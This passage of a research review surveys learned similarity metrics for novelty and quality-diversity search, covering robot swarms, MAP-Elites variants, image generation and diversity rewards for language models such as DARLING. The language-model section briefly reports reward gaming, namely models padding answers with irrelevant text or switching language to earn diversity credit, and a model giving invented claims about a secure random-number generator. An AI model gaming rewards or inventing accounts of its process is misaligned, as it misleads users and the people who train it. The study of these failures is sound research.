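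The ablation, which compares versions of the method with parts removed to measure their effect, introduced the human labels and the filter in the same step, so any gain at that step could come from either. There was also no search using an encoder trained only on the rotated and cropped copies. The 3% and 19% therefore can't be attributed to the labels alone.

### Mixed swarms

The later study by Mattson, Clark and Brown was a harder test. Each swarm had 24 single-sensor robots, some following one controller and the rest another. Eight wheel speeds and the ratio of the two types of robot give about 190 billion possible swarms. The researchers eventually found 23 distinct behaviours among them, including a snake-like line of robots that chases others.

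The researchers compared three embeddings: the five hand-designed features, the encoder from the first study, and ResNet-18, a network trained to classify photographs. The first study's encoder had learned only from swarms of identical robots. For each embedding, the researchers collected 5,000 swarms through novelty search and another 5,000 at random, then used the embedding to choose 20 representatives from each collection. The results in the table are averages over two versions of each embedding and three clustering methods.

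| Embedding | Distinct behaviours, novelty search | Distinct behaviours, random swarms | Dull representatives, novelty search | Dull representatives, random swarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 8.2 | 6.6 | 35% | 34% |
| Encoder from the first study | 7.2 | 7.1 | 48% | 34% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 66% | 27% |

The learned encoder gave novelty search almost no advantage over random sampling. ResNet-18 sorted random swarms well but was the worst guide for the search, and random sampling beat novelty search in all six comparisons that used ResNet-18. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the search spent much of its time on behaviours that the network scored as different but a person would find incoherent. As with the image metrics, an embedding that works well on ordinary samples can fail when an algorithm searches for whatever it scores highly. Each result comes from only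 three runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

This is also a reason for caution about other general-purpose features. *Semantic analysis of behavior in a DNA-functionalized molecular swarm* (2026) proposes using CLIP features to optimise swarms of protein filaments.

### Letting a person choose during the search

Mattson and colleagues then gave the person a different role. After each of 50 generations, the program showed the person the three most novel behaviours, and the person saved any that seemed interesting and distinct. These choices didn't affect the metric or the direction of the search. This method found an average of 16.7 behaviours per run, 91% more than the best fully automatic method.

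Much of that difference may reflect how much the person watched. They saw 150 behaviours with the new procedure and 20 with the automatic methods. When they watched 150 random swarms, they found about 12 distinct behaviours, so novelty search yielded nearly five more for the same amount of viewing. Swarm Chemistry, an older method in which a person selects the swarms that produce the next generation, yielded about 13.

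The researchers themselves defined the 23 categories and judged which behaviours were interesting and distinct, so the results don't show what other people would call new. *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) presents the procedure as a way to bring the reported behaviours closer to a person's idea of novelty. It also suggests using learned similarity to reward a team of robots for approaching a desired state.

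### Training without labels and testing on real robots

In 2025, the group dropped human labels from training altogether. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, trained an encoder on 6,000 simulated videos with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses altered copies. For two copies i and j of the same video, the loss is

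L = −log [exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i,k)/τ)]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including j, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. With 1,000 videos in a batch, each copy has one partner and 1,998 copies to move away from. Some of these may show the same behaviour, and without labels the method pushes them apart anyway.

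The new encoder still did better than the earlier ones. Among ten representatives per run, it found an average of 2.6 distinct behaviours, not counting "random", compared with 2.0 for the 2023 method with human labels and 1.6 for the hand-designed features. Only the new encoder found dispersal. These results show that a search can do well without human labels, but not that labels are useless, because there were three runs per method and the two learned encoders also differed in their design and input. People still labelled 500 test videos and identified the behaviours that the search returned.

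Mattson and colleagues also tested the results on eight real robots. They had first improved the robots' sensors, added bumpers, and matched the simulator's friction and speeds to measurements. Searches in this simulator, including those with hand-designed features, produced 30 coherent controllers, and 27 of them worked within three attempts.

For comparison, they ran the search three more times in the original simulator, where robots could slide along walls and past each other without friction. Of the 18 coherent controllers from these runs, only five worked on the real robots within three attempts. The runs also produced wall following and milling, which had not appeared in the improved simulator and never worked on the real robots. Novelty search rewarded these behaviours because they did differ from the others in simulation, and a better similarity metric would not have shown that real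 robots couldn't perform them.

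## Quality diversity with a learned measure of variety

Novelty search scores a candidate only by how far it differs from earlier ones, so it keeps a useless robot controller as readily as a useful one. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. It needs an objective that scores how good a solution is and a measure that describes what kind of solution it is. The objective is often easy to write down, but the measure is harder, and several groups have tried to learn it from similarity judgments.

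### One best solution per cell

Most of this work uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015. The measure gives each solution a few numbers, its traits, and the algorithm divides the space of traits into a grid of cells, called the archive. It then works as follows:

1. It creates some random solutions and puts each in the cell that matches its traits.
2. It picks a stored solution and alters it slightly at random.
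3. It scores the new solution and works out which cell it belongs to.
4. It stores the new solution if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one, and otherwise discards it. Then it returns to step 2.

Keeping the best solution in each cell stops the search from converging on a single high-scoring region, as *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains.

*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for pictures of a hiker, with the hiker's age and the temperature they are dressed for as traits. If a new picture of a young hiker in winter clothes scores 0.6 and the archive already has such a picture with a score of 0.7, the new one is not added. A picture of an old hiker in summer clothes that scores only 0.4 is added if its cell is empty. Solutions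 compete only with others in the same cell, and a mediocre one can later be the starting point for a good one in a neighbouring cell.

Coverage and the QD score describe the result. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution. The QD score is the sum of the objective over all filled cells, so it rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a better solution for a filled one.

Age and clothing are easy to turn into numbers, but a trait such as where the hiker is walking is not. Using many traits doesn't solve the problem. With 20 divisions per trait, two traits give 400 cells and ten give about 10 trillion. Even when Tjanaka and colleagues kept the number of cells at 10,000 in a standard benchmark, MAP-Elites filled 51% of them with two traits and only 2% with ten. A learned measure for this algorithm must therefore have few dimensions.

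### Fitting two traits to similarity judgments

QDHF, short for quality diversity through human feedback, is the method of Ding and colleagues. It starts from features that someone has already chosen, such as the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for a picture. A linear map W then reduces them to two traits:

z = W f(x)

where x is the solution, f(x) its features and z its position in the grid. For pictures, W contains 2 × 512 = 1,024 numbers. The program fits them to triplet judgments with the triplet hinge loss.

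Nobody specifies the two traits in advance. In a search for pictures of a bear in a national park, one axis of the finished grid ran from large bears to small ones and from land to water, while the other ran from rocky to green landscapes.

### Why early judgments stop being useful

At the start of a search, people can judge only random solutions, which are mostly poor. Suppose these vary a lot in width and hardly at all in height. The answers then depend almost entirely on width and barely constrain the weight given to height. If the search later finds good solutions of very different heights, the map may put them all in the same cell, in which case the archive will keep only one.

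QDHF therefore spreads its judgments over the search. It uses a quarter of them on the initial random solutions. After 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, it draws new triplets from the archive, each time using another quarter of the judgments, and refits W to all the judgments so far. It also recomputes the cell of every stored solution, because refitting W changes the solutions' positions.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues built an offline version that collects the same number of judgments on random solutions before the search begins. They also tested AURORA, an unsupervised method that compresses the features into two numbers while preserving as much of their variation as possible.

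### A robot arm and a maze

The first test used a simulated robot arm with ten joints. The objective rewarded similar joint angles, and the true traits were the horizontal and vertical position of the arm's tip. Ding and colleagues sorted each method's solutions into a grid by these traits and computed the QD score on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this once for all the solutions the search produced and once for those in its final archive.

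| Measure used in the search | Every solution produced | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best version in each column | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| QDHF, offline version | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 |

QDHF beat its offline version by 18 points with the same number of judgments, which supports spreading the judgments out. Refitting also raised AURORA's score over all solutions, from 38.5 to 53.0 in one version and from 38.4 to 45.9 in another, so measures fitted to early solutions become outdated even when no judgments are involved.

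The first column shows that the learned traits guided the search almost as well as the true ones. The second column gives the score of the archive that a QDHF user receives, which was only three quarters of the score of the archive built with the true positions. Whenever the learned map put two different tip positions in the same cell, the program discarded one of them.

Even a map with perfect distances can waste cells, because triplet judgments don't determine its rotation. If the true traits fill a square and the learned map rotates it by 45 degrees, the upright grid needed to contain it has twice the area, and half of its cells stay empty.

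In the second test, a small wheeled robot had to reach as many different places in a maze as possible.

| Measure used in the search | Every solution produced | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best version in each column | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, offline version | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 42.7 | 42.7 |

In the maze, the search with QDHF again came close to the search with the true traits, but its final archive scored no better than the baselines'. It covered slightly more cells, 27% against 24% for the offline version.

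In both tests, a program answered the triplet questions in place of people. It used the true positions and gave 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. Its answers were always correct and depended on only two traits, the same number that QDHF learns.

The features also made the true traits unusually easy to recover. For the arm, they were the sines and cosines of the angles at which its ten segments point. If the segments are equally long, the tip's horizontal position is proportional to the sum of the cosines and its vertical position to the sum of the sines, so a linear map could reproduce the true traits exactly. In the maze, the features were the robot's positions throughout its run, and the true trait was the last of them. These tests show that QDHF can find the right traits when the features contain them in a simple form, but human ideas of variety may be harder to extract.

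The maze results may have been weaker because there was too little data. The arm has 20 features, so W contains 40 numbers, and 1,000 judgments are plenty to determine them. A run through the maze lasts 250 steps, which gives about 500 features, so W contains about 1,000 numbers, and there were only 200 judgments to determine them.

### DivHF: the most similar and the most different pair

Another group posted a closely related method, DivHF, in October 2023, eight days before QDHF. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) show a person three solutions and ask which two are most alike and which two differ most. The answers rank all three distances, whereas an odd-one-out choice identifies only the smallest.

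Training then compares the most similar pair with the most different one. Any two pairs from three items share an item, so this is a triplet judgment with the shared item as the reference. DivHF fits these judgments with the probabilistic triplet loss instead of QDHF's hinge loss, and uses the cosine similarity of the learned traits instead of a distance. It also replaces the linear map with a neural network that takes a robot's whole movement as input.

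Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots. The true traits were the share of time each foot touches the ground. A program again answered the questions, this time 25,000 of them. The table compares DivHF with the same network trained on a hinge loss like QDHF's. Accuracy is the share of new questions on which the model orders all three pairs correctly, and guessing would give 17%. The QD score is a percentage of the score reached with the true traits.

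| Robot | Accuracy, hinge | Accuracy, DivHF | QD score, hinge | QD score, DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36% | 56% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 56% | 66% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 61% | 72% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 31% | 31% | 29% | 48% |

DivHF was more accurate on three robots, but its search wasn't clearly better on any of them. On the fourth, the two models were equally accurate, but DivHF's search was much better. The experiment compares only the two loss functions. All the judgments were collected before the search, so it doesn't test QDHF's repeated relabelling, which might narrow the large gap between both methods and the true traits.

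### Does accuracy predict a good search?

Ding and colleagues varied the number of judgments for the robot arm and found that using more led to a higher QD score. The score also closely tracked the map's accuracy on held-out judgments. If this holds generally, a researcher can measure accuracy while collecting judgments and stop when it no longer improves. Without true traits to compare against, the researcher has no other direct way to tell whether the search is optimising for the right kind of variety.

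The results from the walking robots suggest a weaker connection. Wang and colleagues tried six learned measures on each robot, including an unsupervised one. Ranking the six by accuracy and by QD score gives a rank correlation of 0.89 for Ant, 0.71 for Walker2D, 0.60 for Humanoid and 0.09 for HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the measure with the best QD score had only the fourth-best accuracy. With only six measures, these correlations are rough, but they are a reason not to choose between two methods on accuracy alone. Accuracy is probably a better guide to whether one method has enough data. Wang and colleagues found that 10,000 questions could be too few for their method, and they call the large number of questions it needs a limitation.

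Wrong answers do more damage to the archive than to the search. Ding and colleagues reversed some of the simulated judgments for the robot arm at random:

| Judgments reversed | Every solution produced | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 35.4 |

When a fifth of the answers were wrong, QDHF still did better than the offline version with perfect answers, but its final archive lost over a third of its score. A 20% error rate is realistic when people judge close comparisons. Random errors are relatively harmless because they partly cancel out, but if annotators consistently ignore a trait, the learned metric will miss it no matter how many answers they give.

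### Varied pictures from one prompt

QDHF's third test had no ground-truth traits. Ding and colleagues altered the random noise from which Stable Diffusion starts, searching for varied pictures from a single prompt. The objective was the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt. The archive had 400 cells.

DreamSim, the image metric trained on people's triplet answers, supplied 10,000 predicted judgments about the pictures. The baseline generated 2,000 pictures from random noise, the same number as QDHF, and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. A second baseline chose starting noise that was as varied as possible. The table gives averages over 100 simple prompts, such as "an image of a cat on the sofa".

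| Method | CLIP score | Average DreamSim distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 67.64 | 0.405 |
| Varied noise | 67.87 | 0.412 |
| QDHF | 68.47 | 0.517 |

Varying the noise barely changed the distance between pictures, so very different noise can still produce similar pictures. QDHF increased this distance by 28% without lowering the CLIP score.

These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the search, because both baselines simply kept the pictures with the highest CLIP scores, regardless of variety. One could test this by sorting the 2,000 random pictures into QDHF's learned grid and keeping the best one in each cell. If that produced nearly as much variety, most of the gain would be due to the learned traits, and the evolutionary search would add little.

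### DreamSim as teacher and examiner

DreamSim both supplied the training judgments and measured the variety of the results. QDHF had to capture those judgments with two traits computed from CLIP features, so the increase from 0.405 to 0.517 was not guaranteed. The increase shows that QDHF can spread pictures out according to the similarity measure it learned from, but not whether that measure is accurate. If DreamSim overestimates the difference between two kinds of picture, training on its judgments encourages the search to produce both, and the final measurement counts the same error as variety.

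The CLIP score has a similar problem, since it was both the objective and the reported measure of quality.

For each prompt, 50 Mechanical Turk workers provided an independent check by comparing two unlabelled grids of 16 pictures, one from QDHF and one from the random baseline.

| Question | QDHF | Baseline | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
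| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |

People saw more variety, so the gain in DreamSim distance was not just an artefact of measuring with the same metric. They usually, but not always, preferred the more varied set, which no similarity metric could have shown. For pictures of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found QDHF's set more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline's. Some said they liked pictures with a clearer focus on the subject.

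The way Ding and colleagues chose the 16 pictures may have increased the difference. They selected QDHF's pictures evenly from across its archive, but selected the baseline pictures with the highest CLIP scores.

The question about diversity was also vague. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* tested what happens when nobody tells annotators which attribute to consider. It used sets of pictures built so that the right answer for one attribute was known. Annotators who weren't told the attribute gave that answer 30% of the time for sets of four pictures and 27% for sets of eight, no better than chance. Naming the attribute raised this to 83% and 53%, and asking annotators to count its variants before answering raised the figure for sets of eight to 78%. The low scores may reflect annotators having a different kind of variety in mind, rather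 than being unable to see variety. QDHF's study therefore shows that its pictures varied more in some respect that people noticed, but it doesn't identify that respect.

Workers also judged pictures of two objects with set colours, such as "a brown car and a red clock". In Stable Diffusion's pictures, the red often spreads to the car. Workers found QDHF's set more accurate 52.8% of the time and the baseline's 40.6%. The two sets had almost the same average CLIP score, 71.77 and 71.58, so the automatic score again barely reflected the difference that people saw. Greater variety probably helps here because it gives the generator more chances to get the combination right.

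For the prompt "an image of urban downtown", QDHF found day and night scenes but little variety among them. Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim, which supplied the similarity judgments, doesn't generalise well to different kinds of cityscape. Relabelling can't correct this, because every new round of judgments also comes from DreamSim.

### Triplets built from fitness

*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) also uses triplets, but builds them from the objective, or fitness, without any judge of similarity. For each stored solution, the program draws two others at random. It treats the one whose fitness is closer to the stored solution's as similar and the other as dissimilar, then trains an encoder with the triplet loss. The margin is the smallest distance between any two solutions in the archive, so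 it adapts as the archive changes.

Suppose three walking robots move at speeds of 10, 9 and 2. The first two count as similar, even if one hops and the other runs. An encoder could satisfy every such triplet by placing all solutions on a line according to speed, but that encoding would be useless for collecting different ways of walking.

Coiffard and colleagues instead want the single best solution to a problem in which following immediate improvements leads to a dead end. They use variety only to keep intermediate solutions that might lead to the best one. AURORA's usual training filled much of the archive with poor walkers, whereas training with fitness triplets kept a more even range from poor to good. At regular intervals, the full method also keeps only the best solution and a random 5% of the archive, so that early solutions don't dominate the learned features.

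The table shows the median fitness of the best solution over 20 runs. Higher is better, and zero would mean reaching the goal of the maze.

| Task | Hand-designed traits | AURORA | Fitness triplets and extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,809 | 2,532 | 5,115 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,713 | 6,531 | 6,951 |
| Maze with a four-legged robot | −3.83 | −4.52 | −3.16 |

The triplets helped with walking, and the extinctions helped mainly with mazes. In a simpler maze like the one used for QDHF, all three methods reached the goal, but the full method needed about three times as many attempts as the one using hand-designed traits. Fitness triplets treat robots that end up equally far from the goal as similar, even when they are in different corridors, so they can't replace similarity judgments when the aim is variety for its own sake.

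### Searching without a small grid

Newer papers question whether a few traits and a fixed grid are a good way to store variety. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) argues that grids don't suit learned features. An alternative is to store solutions in a list and compare the distances between them directly, which works in any number of dimensions.

In *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026) did this with all 768 numbers of a DreamSim embedding. Each picture's score is its average distance to the nearest pictures that match the prompt better. A picture therefore survives if few others match the prompt better, or if those that do are far away. Their program also alters pictures in the directions that most change the generator's internal features, instead of at random.

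They compared this with QDHF on 36 prompts. Both methods altered pictures in the same way and had room for 64 results. FID, the last measure in the table, compares the features of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower values are better.

| Result | QDHF | Full DreamSim embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures kept | 48.8 | 62.7 |
| Average distance between pictures | 0.28 | 0.47 |
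| Sum of CLIP scores | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| FID | 122.2 | 81.9 |

Pictures from ordinary random noise had an FID of 100.1, so QDHF did worse than no search on this measure. Janmohamed and colleagues suggest that reducing the embedding to two traits loses too much information.

These numbers make the comparison look clearer than it is. QDHF learned to approximate DreamSim's judgments from CLIP features, while the new method searched directly in the DreamSim space used to measure variety. This makes the evaluation more circular than the original study's. The difference in CLIP scores comes entirely from the number of pictures, since the average per picture is 0.33 for both. FID is an independent check, but it mixes quality with variety, and everyday photographs are an odd standard for prompts such as "a cube made of porcupine". No people compared the results. QDHF's small grid also lets a user look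 along its axes and see what varies, an advantage these figures don't measure.

Janmohamed and colleagues also found that measured variety can rise while the results get worse. Without a minimum CLIP score, the average distance between pictures increased from 0.47 to 0.67, but many no longer matched the prompt. One picture that should have shown a "knight holding a long sword" showed an old man with a walking stick. A distance function correctly measures such a picture as different, so a separate check, such as a minimum CLIP score, has to reject it.

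Tjanaka and colleagues let the user describe the desired variety with examples. For the hikers, they supplied 10,000 landscape photographs, made each one a cell, and used CLIP to match each hiker to a landscape. The search found hikers in thick jackets for mountains and lighter clothes for beaches, but filled only 377 of the 10,000 cells. This method avoids the need for similarity judgments, provided that CLIP matches images the way the user wants.

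Language models can also do part of the work. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the prompts and CLIP features to help measure novelty. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) samples many possible definitions of the traits instead of asking an expert for one.

*QD-Rec* (2026) searches for varied recommendations and replaces the distance threshold with a language model, which compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is new. The archive kept growing throughout the search, but the average distance between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The later entries were probably distinct ideas within the region already covered, and adding such entries barely changes the average distance.

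## Language models: rewarding answers that differ in meaning

Language models often repeat the same answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o five times for the best car to get in 2023, and it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight people named eight different cars. Across all the prompts, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers in ten attempts. Newer models still have this problem. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.8 different answers in 64 attempts.

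Showing a model its previous answers and asking for another raised variety to roughly the human level in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But this doesn't help when many people each ask once. DARLING, a method from September 2025, instead rewards the model during training for answers that differ in meaning.

### Why rewarding quality narrows the answers

Many language models go through reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores each. The advantage of answer i is

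A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

This objective does not reward variety. If one answer scores 0.90 and another 0.89, the model maximises its average reward by always giving the first. Even equally good answers can become less equal in probability. Suppose a model gives good answer A 60% of the time, good answer B 20% of the time, and bad answers otherwise. If good answers earn 1 and bad ones 0, the average reward is 0.8, and both good answers are 0.2 above it. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable score, an average training step raises that score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage before the division. This product is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B, so A becomes even more likely relative to B.

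*DyJR* (2026) reports an extreme loss of variety in a model trained on five families of solutions for turning questions into database queries. After GRPO, for 95% of questions, the model's 32 answers used only one family.

### Different words, same meaning

A model can reword an answer without changing its content, so rewarding unusual word sequences may not make its answers differ in meaning. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the paper that introduced DARLING, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO reduced an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.28 different answers per prompt to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

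Li and colleagues also tried rewarding four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, the model learned to add irrelevant text after the solution. In one case, this text was about which parts had been tough and how difficult the problem was. In others, the output switched to another language.

NoveltyBench uses a stricter criterion, functional equivalence, which counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent.

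### How DARLING computes the reward

DARLING adds a measure of meaning to GRPO:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A classifier predicts which answers are equivalent, and the program groups them accordingly.
3. The program calculates each answer's diversity, its average distance from the other answers. The distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups.
4. A reward model scores the answer's quality, and the program multiplies this score by the diversity.
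5. Training raises the probability of answers whose combined reward is above the group's average.

For n answers, the diversity of answer i is

Div(i) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ d(i, j)

where the sum runs over the other answers.

Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, labelled A to D, and A and B both play on the two meanings of "bug". A and B each differ from two of the other three jokes, so each has a diversity of 2/3. C and D each differ from all three others, so each has a diversity of 1. The quality scores in the table are invented.

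| Joke | Quality | Advantage, quality only | Diversity | Combined reward | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.300 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.4 | −0.075 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.100 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.225 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.400 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.275 |

As in DARLING, the advantages here are not divided by the standard deviation. Training on quality alone would favour A most, but training on the combined reward favours C most and now discourages B, the weaker of the two "bug" jokes. D remains the worst despite being different.

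Multiplication can still favour a poor answer. If seven of eight answers are equivalent and have a quality of 0.9, each gets a reward of 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. If the eighth differs and has a quality of only 0.2, it gets a higher reward of 0.2. If all eight are equivalent, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt about which is best.

### A thousand human labels

For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves as equivalent or not, used 1,000 to train a classifier and kept 100 for testing. The classifier's accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. They give no figure for agreement between annotators, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from ambiguous pairs.

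Li and colleagues used the same labels to train a classifier that can process longer answers. It agreed with 78% of the 100 test labels, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did when given the same question. At that rate, it would get about 1.5 of the seven comparisons for each answer wrong on average. With 100 test pairs, the true accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower.

The classifier then judged up to 2.8 million pairs of answers during training, whereas people had provided 1,000 labels. Training made ten passes through 10,000 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt, which form 28 pairs.

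For mathematics, the equivalence labels came from Llama 3.3 rather than people. It compared pairs of solutions written by eight models and labelled whether they used different strategies. A classifier trained on these labels agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 held-out examples, which does not measure its agreement with people.

### Results on writing and mathematics

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on general requests. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the models' answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length. It also shows the average number of different answers on NoveltyBench. DivPO trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is both good and unusual.

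| Training | Preferred, 8B model | Different answers, 8B | Preferred, 70B model | Different answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO, bonus for improbable answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING gave the best quality and the most variety for both models. For the smaller one, it kept most of the variety that GRPO would have removed. It also scored highest on a creative-writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it was strongest in originality and avoiding clichés.

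DARLING's gain came partly from the equivalence labels and partly from no longer dividing advantages by the standard deviation. That division turns tiny, noisy differences in quality into large ones. On the 8B model, the diversity reward produced 3.35 different answers with the division and 5.49 without it. Removing the division from ordinary GRPO gave 2.28.

Other choices mattered less. Adding the quality and diversity scores after putting them on a common scale gave 5.23 different answers and slightly lower quality. Multiplying the quality score by the four-word measure instead gave similar quality but only 3.59 different answers.

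The classifier that NoveltyBench uses to count different answers learned from the same labels as the classifier in the reward, so NoveltyBench is not an independent test here. DreamSim had the same problem when it both guided and measured variety in pictures. People also did not compare the models' answers. In one example, the 70B model picked the number 53 four times before training. Afterwards it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, with long explanations that included invented claims about using a secure random-number generator. Li and colleagues count a repeated choice with a new explanation as meaningfully different, but someone who only wanted a number would probably disagree.

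In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so diversity can increase the reward only for correct solutions. The table gives averages over four competition benchmarks for two Qwen3 models.

| Training | 4B, one attempt | 4B, any of 128 | 14B, one attempt | 14B, any of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 50.2% | 19.3% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% | 32.2% | 60.0% |
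| Correctness × four-word measure | 22.5% | 54.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% | 36.1% | 70.2% |

More variety should help when only one of 128 attempts has to succeed. The improvement on a single attempt is more surprising. Li and colleagues attribute it to exploration, since a model that keeps trying different strategies during training finds more that work.

### A yes/no judgment or a graded distance

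A yes/no judgment of whether two answers differ in meaning doesn't capture degrees of difference, such as a joke about cats being closer to a joke about dogs than to a sonnet. This can be an advantage in a reward, because the model gains nothing by moving two answers further apart once they count as different. With a graded embedding distance, the model can keep increasing its reward by making its answers stranger.

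A graded distance also depends on which features of the texts its encoder compares. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) finds that an encoder sensitive to writing style can't capture diversity of meaning, and that even encoders designed to capture meaning can rank the same sets of texts differently.

Two stories, A and C, can also be clearly different even though each shares enough with a third story, B, to count as equivalent to it. An embedding can represent this easily by placing B between A and C, but groups can't represent it because all the stories in a group must be equivalent to each other.

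NoveltyBench compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. If the stories arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A. C joins them if the program compares it with B, but starts its own group if the program compares it with A. DARLING's formula would give diversities of 0, 0 and 0 in the first case and ½, ½ and 1 in the second, so the reward would depend on chance. Averaging the classifier's judgements without forming groups would give ½, 0 and ½ every time.

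A model can game either kind of reward. It only has to change an answer enough to cross a yes/no classifier's decision boundary, for instance by adding a new explanation. It can increase an embedding distance by changing the answer's language, length or format.

Albalak and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare DARLING with a method that multiplied quality by an answer's average embedding distance from the others in its group. They scored 64 answers per prompt with a different encoder from the one used in training. A language model judged quality, and NoveltyBench's classifier counted the different answers.

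| Training | Quality | Embedding diversity | Different answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| Average embedding distance | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

The embedding reward produced more varied answers, while DARLING produced higher-quality ones. The embedding reward scored higher even on the count based on yes/no equivalence, the kind of variety DARLING rewards. The two methods also used different quality terms, and DARLING trained for ten passes instead of two, so the type of distance may not explain the whole difference. The embedding reward made the model's answers terse, sometimes a single line, while DARLING made them long and full of headings and lists.

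Albalak and colleagues then added a reward for distance from the original model's answers and increased the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 64. The distance kept growing, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of different answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5. Their own method leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a hint for each answer. Without the added distance reward, this method produced 39.5 different answers with a quality of 88.2, although its training also relies on embedding distances.

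### Embedding rewards without human similarity judgments

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards an answer for its distance from the nearest other answer instead of its average distance from the others. The model writes six answers, each after an instruction such as "You are role 1". An answer earns credit for distance only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on five answers by the original model. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and odd formatting. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its different roles.

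The full method raised average embedding distance on open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with about 0.2 for two versions of DARLING. The increase was much smaller, from 0.400 to 0.472, when measured by a separate classifier trained on a language model's judgments of whether one text implies another. Much of the larger gain may therefore be specific to the kind of distance the method optimised. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title.

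This method and the embedding reward tested by Albalak and colleagues both use an existing text encoder unchanged, and neither fits its distance to human similarity judgments.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a model Tibetan by rewarding text whose embedding was close to that of a reference text. Their encoder learned from pairs of Chinese and Tibetan translations, not from people's similarity judgments. It places both languages in one space, so text that mixed the two could earn a high reward. To prevent this, they added a check that the output used the right script. The method preserved more of the model's Chinese reading ability than ordinary fine-tuning did.

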